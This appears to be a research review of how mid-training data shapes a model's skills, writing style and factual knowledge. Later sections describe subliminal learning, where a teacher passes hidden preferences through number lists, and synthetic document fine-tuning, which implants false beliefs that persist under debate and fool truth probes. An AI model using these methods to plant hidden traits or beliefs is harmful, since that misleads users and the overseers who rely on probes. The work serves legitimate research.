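A mathematics textbook contains facts, proofs and exercises in a deliberate order, and any of these features could help a model. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) broke down 2,118 university textbooks to find out which do. They used the results for fine-tuning, but the comparison is also relevant to choosing mid-training data.

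Language models extracted each theorem and its proof as a question and answer. They then searched for steps the proof skipped, turned each into a separate small problem, and wrote out the missing argument. Nearly half of the dataset's approximately 380,000 question-answer pairs came from these skipped steps. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on almost all of the pairs raised its average score on six tests from 29.2% to 45.8%.

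Question format alone cannot explain the gain. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on OpenMathInstruct-1, which has 1.8 million mathematics problems with solutions, and its average stayed at 29.1%. As they acknowledge, the two collections differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in scores to the textbooks' content.

The written-out steps seem to help. Removing the gap problems lowered the score on exercises from unseen textbooks from 43.9% to 38.7%, and on ProofNet, another test of proofs, from 43.0% to 36.2%, but it also removed nearly half the examples. And because language models wrote the missing steps, part of the benefit may come from their knowledge of mathematics rather than from the books.

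The evidence on training order is mixed. In small runs on single subjects, training on the chapters in order gave scores 5.7 to 8.5 points higher than training on them in reverse. With the full set, keeping the chapters in order added only 0.25 points on the textbook exercises compared with shuffling everything. Putting the gap problems first within each stage added another 3.7 points.

Mid-training experiments also suggest that content and worked steps matter. Wang and colleagues got most of their early gains from mathematical web pages. Replacing a tenth of that text with question-answer pairs improved the base model only slightly. After RL, pairs with long solutions brought a large further benefit, while pairs with short solutions brought none unless the mixture also included a little instruction data. In tests for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added written-out reasoning about tasks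 such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to its problem. This raised mathematics scores by about 14 points and scores on two coding tests by about 14 and 20, compared with a run that already had plenty of mathematics and code.

Akter and colleagues kept the question format fixed during fine-tuning. When they used only examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens, the average mathematics score rose from 28.4 to 61.0, but the instruction-following score fell from 57.6 to 39.9. The questions with long answers may also be harder, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the steps.

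Textbook style alone seems to do little, judging by the rewriting experiments of Niklaus and colleagues. No study covered here varies content, worked steps and question format separately, and Wang and colleagues leave separating format from content to future work.

### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that practice on the kind of task in a benchmark can distort comparisons between models, even if no model has trained on the benchmark's own questions. A model that has practised thousands of other multiple-choice questions may score better than an equally knowledgeable model that has not. On this view, much of the apparent gain from mid-training comes from familiarity with tests.

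A rise in multiple-choice scores can come from learning to handle the options, without any new knowledge. Some evidence for this comes from *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tracked when a model learned to use the same facts in different tasks. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, but needed 99,000 to pick the fact from several options. It could reliably judge whether a statement was true only at the long-context stage, the last part of its pretraining.

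Developers also choose data that resembles the tests. Wang and colleagues found that question-answer sets derived from GSM8K and MATH prepared Llama for RL better than pairs made from ordinary web pages, but they measured this partly on GSM8K and MATH500. Mid-training data can also contain the test itself. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which such leaks made spurious rewards work as well as genuine ones in RL.

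But familiarity with multiple choice can't explain the largest gains, which came on tasks where the model must produce an answer or a program. Olmo 3 improved by 36 points in mathematics and 12 in code, and by only 3 on multiple-choice science questions. Familiarity with how worked solutions look could still account for some of the mathematics gain.

Giving both models the same practice before comparing them is a stronger check, because a lead that came only from knowing the format should shrink. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, all the models had the same kind of fine-tuning, and those with early reasoning data still averaged 35.9, against 26.6 for the control. After RL on identical problems, the best of them led the control by almost 19 points.

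Mid-training also improved OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model on a test its developers could not have aimed at. The benchmark in *How2Everything* (2026), which scores models on step-by-step instructions for practical tasks, appeared more than a year after the model. The model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of pretraining, then to 22.3 with mid-training and 27.4 with post-training. Instruction-following data in the mid-training mix may have contributed to the gain.

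Zhang and colleagues most directly rule out a change of format as the explanation for the gain, because they used the same kind of artificial word problem in pretraining, mid-training and testing. Adding mid-training before RL still improved performance on problems longer than any in training. Their models had 100 million weights and did arithmetic, so the result shows that the gain can be real, but not how much of a large model's benchmark improvement is real.

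## How does the choice of data shape a model's writing style?

A model that learns to predict textbook chapters and worked solutions also learns their wording and layout. It is harder to tell how much of this remains in the finished assistant, because post-training also changes a model's writing, and most studies compare models that differ in many ways at once.

### Measuring style

Style consists of the features of a text that could change without changing its content. One is register, the kind of language that suits a situation, such as writing a legal notice or messaging a friend. The frequency of contractions and pronouns and the ratio of nouns to verbs give a rough measure of register. A program can also record the average and spread of sentence length, and count headings, list items and hedges such as "may" or "perhaps" per thousand words.

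Stock phrases need a comparison. Suppose a phrase occurs $a$ times in collection A, which has $N_A$ words, and $b$ times in collection B, which has $N_B$ words. The log ratio is

$$R = \log_2 \frac{(a + 0.5)/N_A}{(b + 0.5)/N_B}$$

When $R$ is 0, the phrase is equally common in both collections, and each increase of 1 doubles the ratio. The 0.5 keeps the ratio finite when one collection lacks the phrase. If a phrase occurs 500 times in 10 million words of model output and 30 times in 30 million words of human text, $R$ is about 5.6, so the phrase is roughly 50 times as common in the output. When a phrase occurs only a few times, the ratio can be large by chance.

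Measuring variety across samples requires many answers to the same prompt. A common method converts each answer to an embedding and measures the average distance between the embeddings. This captures variety of meaning, which can change in the opposite direction from variety of wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of Olmo 3 write stories. From the base model to the finished reasoning model, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

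Another approach is to test whether a classifier can identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2024 versions of five chatbots and for four open base models. They then removed or altered one kind of information at a time and retrained the classifier.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, five chatbots (chance 20%) | Accuracy, four base models (chance 25%) |
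|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Only headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Summary by another model | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Word choice provides much of the information that identifies a chatbot, and formatting alone is enough most of the time. But the classifier could still identify the model behind most paraphrased responses, so it must also have used content, such as which points a model tends to include. The base-model column is the most relevant to mid-training because it shows that models already write differently before post-training. But those base models differed in size and design as well as data, so data may not explain the whole difference.

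A reader's sense of what "sounds like AI" is a less reliable measure. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares students' chat messages with messages that current models wrote in the style of a private group chat. The models' messages used more verbs and a wider vocabulary. Yet most of the post-trained models used as judges treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship. The researchers suggest that this reflects an outdated stereotype based on how earlier assistants wrote, but they could not test that.

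### From phrase counts to model output

Suppose 20% of a mixture's tokens come from a generator that uses "it is important to note" 50 times per million words, and the other 80% come from sources that use it once per million. Then the mixture contains the phrase

$$0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 1 = 10.8$$

times per million words.

A model that simply reproduced the average would use the phrase at this rate whatever it was writing. But language models predict each token from the text before it, which usually gives clues to the kind of document. Let $q$ be the probability, given those clues, that the document came from the generator. An ideal predictor would then use the phrase at a rate of

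$$50q + 1(1 - q)$$

per million words. After the opening of a synthetic lesson, $q$ might be 0.95, which gives a rate of about 47.6. In the middle of a forum quarrel, $q$ might be 0.01, which gives about 1.5. The average over the whole mixture is still 10.8. If post-training makes every conversation resemble the synthetic lessons, the assistant could use the phrase more than four times as often as the mixture does.

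Sampling can increase the rate further. Developers often set the temperature, which controls randomness, below 1. If a model gives one closing phrase a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 69%.

Mid-training is only a small part of training. If a phrase appeared once per million words in Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens and 10.8 times per million words in its 100 billion mid-training tokens, the average over both would be about 1.2 per million. This average probably understates the effect of mid-training, because models retain late text better than early text.

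*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) shows that context can strongly affect a model's answers. The researchers asked three base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ..." 100 times each. Llama 3.1's answers varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions. In a preliminary check, the frequency of these comparisons in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which would dominate.

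Models can also learn to use a generator's style as a cue to a text's category. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports on classifiers that sort user requests by purpose. When two categories had only synthetic training examples and the others had human ones, accuracy on those two collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the classifier learning to recognise the two categories by their synthetic style instead of their meaning.

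### What textbooks and summaries add and leave out

Textbooks define terms, keep an even tone, and often end a chapter with a summary or exercises. Summaries keep the main claims and leave out digressions. Neither contains much dialogue, dispute, dialect or storytelling. When the gardener's post about tomatoes was rewritten as a Wikipedia-style paragraph, it lost the neighbour, the disagreement and the first person.

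A model trained on a lot of such text would plausibly write more exposition and more tidy endings. The available measurements support parts of this reasoning, but they are mostly of the training text rather than of models trained on it. *EPSVec* (2026) compares real film reviews with reviews by language models. Instruction-tuned models, the usual choice for generating synthetic data, began their reviews in far fewer ways than people did. Their reviews were also more plainly positive or negative, whereas people often mixed praise and complaint. A classifier trained on real reviews identified sentiment more accurately in the synthetic reviews than in the real ones, which suggests that the synthetic reviews lacked nuance.

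Training on a narrow range of text may also make other kinds of text harder for a model to predict, as suggested by the high loss of the models Kang and colleagues trained on synthetic textbooks. But loss does not measure how a model would write a story or a quarrel.

*Register Always Matters* (2025) comes closer to testing register itself by pretraining models on separate registers of web text. Adding opinion pieces to a mixture of mainly instructional and informational text raised benchmark accuracy considerably, while adding narrative lowered it slightly. The study measured accuracy rather than style, but its result shows how a style can disappear without anyone deciding against it, since a developer following the benchmarks would have a small reason to leave narrative out.

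Developers can also choose a style deliberately. *BeyondWeb* recommends matching the style of training data to how people will use the model, while keeping the generated text varied. For an assistant, this would favour conversation and question-answer text, which could make the base model sound more like an assistant before post-training.

### How a generator's style spreads

A model can pick up another model's style quite precisely by training on its text. Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answer the same prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 base model on each set of answers. A new classifier could tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Both copies started from the same weights, so the difference must have come from fine-tuning.

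This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with a training set written entirely in one style and test prompts similar to those in training. In mid-training, the same text would be a minority of the mixture, alongside other models' output and ordinary web pages. The result therefore shows that style can pass from one model to another, but not how much would pass if the text made up 10% or 20% of the mixture.

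Microsoft's Phi-4, which used synthetic text heavily in pretraining and mid-training, offers indirect evidence that training data can shape style. For each of six models, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the other five wrote an answer, then applied it to the held-out model's answers. Most of Phi-4's answers were classified as ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's. However, 82.8% of Grok's were classified as ChatGPT's, and the classifier had to choose one of the five models even if none was a close match. Such similarity can come from synthetic data produced by the same generator, shared web data or similar post-training.

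### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that generates training data may also pass on traits that no reader could find in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) largely repeats. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention them.

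Cloud and colleagues' theory is that this happens because the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the love of cats. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix of how much each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

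$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student in roughly the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$ and different initial outputs, so the argument no longer applies.

Several experiments fit this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences from Olmo to Qwen, and no notable transfer from Qwen to Olmo. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters passed from teacher to student through unrelated answers when both were the same Qwen model, but a student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

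But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that shared weights are not strictly necessary for a preference to transfer from teacher to student. The paper tested small base models that differed in starting weights, the order of training data, or both. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

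The researchers then replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in Olmo. In some models, then, much of the hidden signal comes from how often each number occurs, as with the phrase counts above.

The effect also depends on context and training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student under its usual system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves with the same prompt and 12.9% did without it. They found no transfer when they updated all the model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when updating all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

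Ordinary transfer seems more important than hidden transfer in mid-training. Synthetic mid-training text often comes from another developer's model, so hidden transfer should usually be weak. Ordinary transfer can still occur between model families, as it did when the fine-tuned Qwen models took on styles from two other families. A developer who generates text with an earlier version of the same model has more reason to worry about hidden traits.

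### Reinforcement learning can settle on one format

Mid-training can leave a model with several ways to write the same thing, and later training may favour one of them. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* using mathematical solutions, whose formats are easy to recognise. They trained models from scratch on mathematical text plus up to three sets of synthetic problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in plain English. After pretraining, a model would sometimes answer in one format and sometimes in another.

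The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. Within one pass over the problems, a model with 150 million weights was giving almost all its answers in TinyGSM's format. Its accuracy also rose most during this period. A separate model of the same size, pretrained only on TinyGSM, increasingly followed finer details of that format, such as its choice of quotation marks, during reinforcement learning.

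Models usually settled on the format that gave the most correct answers at the start, but not always. A model with one billion weights, trained on all three sets, settled on plain English, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Another pair of small models differed only in the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. Both began with roughly similar proportions of the two code formats. After identical reinforcement learning, the model with four passes used TinyGSM's format, while the model with eight passes used OpenMathInstruct1's and was less accurate.

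This pair is direct evidence that the data mixture can change the format of a finished model's answers even when post-training is the same. It also shows that testing the base model may not reveal which format the finished model will use. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some English answers at about the same accuracy, so the format also depends on the reinforcement learning settings. These were small models solving mathematics problems, and the researchers varied the data in pretraining, not in a separate mid-training stage. An assistant's prose has no correct answer to reward, so its style may respond differently to the data mixture.

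### Post-training as the rival cause

The strongest evidence against a large role for mid-training comes from comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of each model the same openings from human-written essays, stories, opinion pieces, news articles and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations about as long as the human originals. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors they used, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

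Post-training clearly makes a large difference here. But a base model should write like a person when it continues a human-written opening, so the test provides little evidence about the style it has learned to associate with lessons or helpful answers.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Supervised fine-tuning had removed most, though not quite all, of the visible difference between two models with separate pretraining.

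Karouzos and colleagues show that the choice of post-training data also affects the variety of a model's output. They compared several versions of Olmo 3 that all came from one mid-trained base model, so mid-training cannot explain the differences between them. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from two teacher models, the first version had 62% less variety of meaning than the base model, averaged over 15 tasks. A version that then trained on data from a wider range of sources had 38% less than the base model after supervised fine-tuning. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning had only 7% less.

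Fortier and colleagues interpret similar evidence differently, arguing that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, and the model developed favourite comparisons for most of the five topics they tested. Adding one example of a topic's existing favourite raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%. One example comparing time to a sandwich, or doubt to old sushi, had no such effect, but five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time were enough for the model to adopt it. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new habit, but this takes more repetition than strengthening an existing one, and commercial fine-tuning sets contain far more than 1,000 examples.

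The researchers trace the preferences to pretraining, but mid-training may also contribute, because the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models they tested had already been through it. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to give uniform answers, which the researchers think may reflect more instruction-like text in its earlier training. Developers often add instruction and question-answer data during mid-training, but the experiment cannot identify which stage was responsible.

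Human preferences may explain why models overuse some words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found evidence from Llama models consistent with human feedback contributing to this overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that such words match the preferences of the workers who give the feedback. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models learn to use em dashes from the large amount of markdown-formatted text in their training data, and that post-training then amplifies the habit. This explanation is plausible but does not come from a controlled experiment.

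### A test that would separate the stages

A developer could separate the two causes by mid-training copies of one pretrained checkpoint on mixtures that differ only in style, then giving every copy the same post-training. One mixture could contain source documents rewritten as textbook lessons, and another could contain the same facts rewritten as letters, arguments and stories. The amount of text, the general web data and the learning rate would be the same for every copy.

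A second post-training recipe would show whether the effect depends on what comes later. Let $s_{A1}$ be a style measure, such as the rate of a stock phrase, for the model with mixture A and recipe 1, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Under recipe 1, the effect of mid-training is

$$s_{A1} - s_{B1}$$

and the amount by which this effect changes between recipes is

$$(s_{A1} - s_{B1}) - (s_{A2} - s_{B2})$$

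If a phrase occurs 30 times per million words after post-training recipe 1 and 5 times after recipe 2, regardless of the mid-training mixture, post-training determines its use. If it occurs 30 times with mixture A and 5 times with mixture B under both recipes, mid-training determines its use. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility, in which the mixture introduces a habit that one recipe amplifies and another suppresses.

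Each combination would need several runs with different random seeds, since the model from a single run could overuse a phrase by chance. The post-training text should not come from the generator that wrote mixture A, because that text could reintroduce the same style. The test prompts should cover several kinds of writing, since chat requests alone could miss an effect that appears in stories or long reports.

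The cost would be modest by the field's standards because the Allen Institute has published both Olmo 3's post-training data and the checkpoints that the KletterMix project used for its small-scale anneals.

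## How does the choice of data shape what a model knows?

A developer who filters and rewrites text also decides which facts a model trains on, how often, and in how many wordings. These choices affect what the training text covers, how easily the model can retrieve a fact when a question requires it, and how consistently it maintains a claim when someone disputes it. These can vary separately, so a model may store a true fact but fail to use it, or keep repeating a false claim after being corrected.

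### Whose pages the filters drop

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had used to filter web pages for GPT-3. The classifier scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

Subject had a large effect on an article's score. Among opinion pieces, one about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Articles also scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in an area with expensive homes and many graduates, but each of these effects was small. For example, a doubling of home values raised a school's average score by one point. By these estimates,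 a school in an entirely rural county would average about 11 points less than one in an entirely urban county where homes cost four times as much and the share of graduates is 34 points higher. The statistical model behind these estimates explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The classifier also gave articles from news sites with a poor record for factual reliability about the same scores as articles from reliable sites.

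*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It tested ten filters, including classifiers based on different definitions of good text. For each classifier, it calculated the share of each group's pages that a developer would keep by taking only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and the share a developer would lose by dropping only the bottom tenth. Both shares would be 10% for every group if the classifier's scores didn't depend on topic.

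| What the classifier treats as good text | Topic kept most often | Topic dropped most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages cited in Wikipedia | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |

Occupations followed the same pattern. A classifier like GPT-3's kept 38% of news correspondents' pages under strict filtering and dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages under lenient filtering. Which pages score well depends on the positive examples used to train the classifier. This one gave news pages high scores, whereas filters like DCLM's seem to score them lower.

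Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even on the same topic. A country's wealth, also unexpectedly, had no significant relationship with its scores. Geography affected filtering mainly through the programs that check whether a page is in English, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the dropped pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of foreign names.

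Newer filters grade pages for educational value, and audits of them are still patchy. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so it is closer to the strict case in *AboutMe*. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) examines a similar filter for Romanian web pages. More than 80% of the unfiltered text was at primary or middle-school level, and the filter removed most of the text written for preschool and primary pupils. This is odd for an educational filter, but it makes sense if simple pages explain less.

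*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audited FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart before any educational filtering. It found some text for every combination of region and cultural topic it checked, but the amount varied between regions by a factor of more than 100. For some regions, a filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's would therefore have little text to choose from.

### From missing pages to missing facts

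Dropping a page removes a fact only if no other page contains it. If a fact is on $n$ pages and a filter keeps each of them with probability $k$, the chance that none survives is

$$(1-k)^n$$

With $k = 0.09$, a fact on 100 pages is almost certain to survive, but a fact on five pages has a 62% chance of disappearing. The risk for obscure facts is probably higher than this, because pages about the same small subject tend to resemble each other, and a filter that rejects one is likely to reject the rest.

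Filtering mid-training data can't delete what the model learned in pretraining, but it can remove the documents that would have repeated a rare fact late in training. Developers also often use similar filters in both stages, so the same fact may have been filtered out of the pretraining data too.

Microsoft's Phi models show that a model can be much better at reasoning than at recalling facts. According to the Phi-4 report, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.1 on GPQA's science questions, against 50.6 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Size probably accounts for more of this gap than Phi-4's synthetic textbooks do, since Qwen2.5 14B, a model of the same size from the same period, scored only 5.4 on SimpleQA. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong,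 which lowers its score by removing some lucky guesses.

Lack of storage space may not be what limits a model's knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), part of a series of controlled experiments, estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 7 billion weights could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, and Phi-4 has twice as many weights. How much a model stores also depends on how long it trains and how much junk the data contains. Putting each page's domain name in front of its text increased storage significantly, apparently because the model could then learn which sites are rich in facts.

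### Stored but not answerable

A model can also fail to answer a question about a fact it can reproduce word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, then tested them with questions about the other half.

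| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies, since they predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Even a larger model trained on the text for 1,350 passes could not answer the questions.

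The order of the facts explains much of this. When a biography always gives the employer fifth, the model predicts it with four other facts already in view, so it learns

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, subject})$$

A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies only the name, and requires

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

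The fixed-order biographies never give the model practice at this. The birth date always came straight after the name, and on that fact the models got 33% of answers right. Shuffling puts the employer first in about one biography in six. With five shuffled versions, this happens at least once for

$$1 - (5/6)^5 \approx 60\%$$

of people. The others probably benefit from the general habit of linking facts to names. Allen-Zhu and Li found that giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one.

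They checked the explanation by training a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal activations just after the person's name. The classifier was right about 2% of the time when the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, and almost every time when it had trained on five shuffled wordings.

Famous facts rarely have this problem, because the web already repeats them in many forms. For rare but important facts, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting the text before fine-tuning. They say that waiting until fine-tuning is often too late to help.

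They also recommend adding questions and answers earlier. When they mixed questions and answers about half the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Mid-training mixtures contain many rewrites and question-answer pairs, so they may well make some stored facts easier to retrieve. But questions and answers made up 80% of the entries in this experiment, far more than in a normal mixture, and they did not test adding them late in training.

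### What summaries leave out

A developer might count summaries as another source of variety. Take this invented passage from a local history site:

> The chain ferry at Orlam began running in 1887. Its last keeper, Edda Voss, lived in the hut on the east bank and chalked up every crossing on the door. On the night of the 1931 flood she took 212 people over. The ferry stopped in 1964, when the road bridge opened, and is now in the county museum.

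A typical summary would be:

> The Orlam chain ferry ran from 1887 until a road bridge replaced it in 1964. It is now in a museum.

The summary rewords the dates but omits Edda Voss, the hut, the chalk marks, the flood and the 212 passengers. Even if the mixture also includes the original, the keeper's name appears in only one wording and always after the ferry's starting date. In that situation, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite the text but not answer questions about it.

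More summaries wouldn't help much, because they would mostly repeat the dates. If each summary has a 5% chance of including the keeper's name, there is about a 77% chance that none of five will include it ($0.95^5$). Five full paraphrases with the sentences in different orders would each include it. Question-answer pairs could also preserve her name, provided the model that writes them is prompted to cover minor details as well as the main point.

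This loss is hard to notice. In DatologyAI's experiments, models trained on plain summaries scored almost as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on synthetic textbooks, but those benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and reasoning, not obscure facts such as who kept the Orlam ferry.

### How training implants false beliefs

Next-token training works the same way on false statements as on true ones. Researchers have used this to change what models "believe", meaning what they consistently behave as if were true. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers generate thousands of news stories, textbook passages and papers that take a claim for granted, then train a model on them as ordinary text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that this worked for all but the most implausible claims.

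Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from believable (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance).

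The beliefs carried over to tasks unlike the training documents. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the cake model would use the wrong temperature. Telling the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles only slightly reduced their agreement with the implanted claims. The models also kept asserting most of the claims through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Models that had only been given the claim in a prompt also applied it in ordinary tasks, but often abandoned it under pressure. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

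Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. On most topics, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's training data ended. Even where the probe succeeds, it may be detecting some quirk of the generated documents rather than disbelief.

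Absurd claims were much less stable. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model gave a claim beforehand predicted fairly accurately how well the claim would take hold.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later tried to get the same effect on demand by training a model on documents that each followed a prompt containing the relevant claim. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but the model still gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns.

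### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to find out what made them effective. Attributing claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference. The documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and did not contradict each other, while realism mattered much less.

The researchers also increased the number of different prompts used to write the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. Results on direct questions about the claim changed little, but the models became much better at applying the claim to related problems. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording made knowledge of true facts usable.

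*Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) reports that training on documents that deny a claim can teach the model the claim. This is plausibly because a denial still has to state the claim. A page that repeats "it is a myth that cakes bake at 450°F" gives the model practice at predicting "450" after "cakes bake at", and a user's later request for a recipe may not contain the word "myth". This would make it riskier than it looks to generate chapters on common misconceptions in bulk.

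### When a textbook generator is wrong

Synthetic data can teach a model false claims without anyone intending it. Suppose the model generating the data has wrongly learned that the fungus behind tomato wilt dies out of garden soil within a year. A developer uses it to write 10,000 lessons, articles and exercises about soil diseases, and 30% of them mention how long the fungus lasts. The training mixture now has 3,000 documents with the same mistake. In the synthetic document finetuning (SDF) experiments, models typically began to treat false claims as true after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

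Human writers make mistakes as well, but they don't usually all make the same one. Suppose five gardeners each have a 90% chance of being right, independently, and anyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are

$$9^5 : 1 = 59{,}049 : 1$$

If one generator that always gives the same answer writes five chapters, they are effectively one opinion, so the odds remain 9 to 1. But the training loss includes all five as separate predictions to improve, just as it would if five different authors had written them.

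Removing near-duplicates would not catch the mistake, because a developer who follows good practice will have deliberately varied the wording. That variety helps a model retrieve true facts, and it would also help the model apply this false one. The mistake is also likely to be plausible, since a capable generator seldom gets basic facts such as gravity wrong, and plausible falsehoods held up best under questioning.

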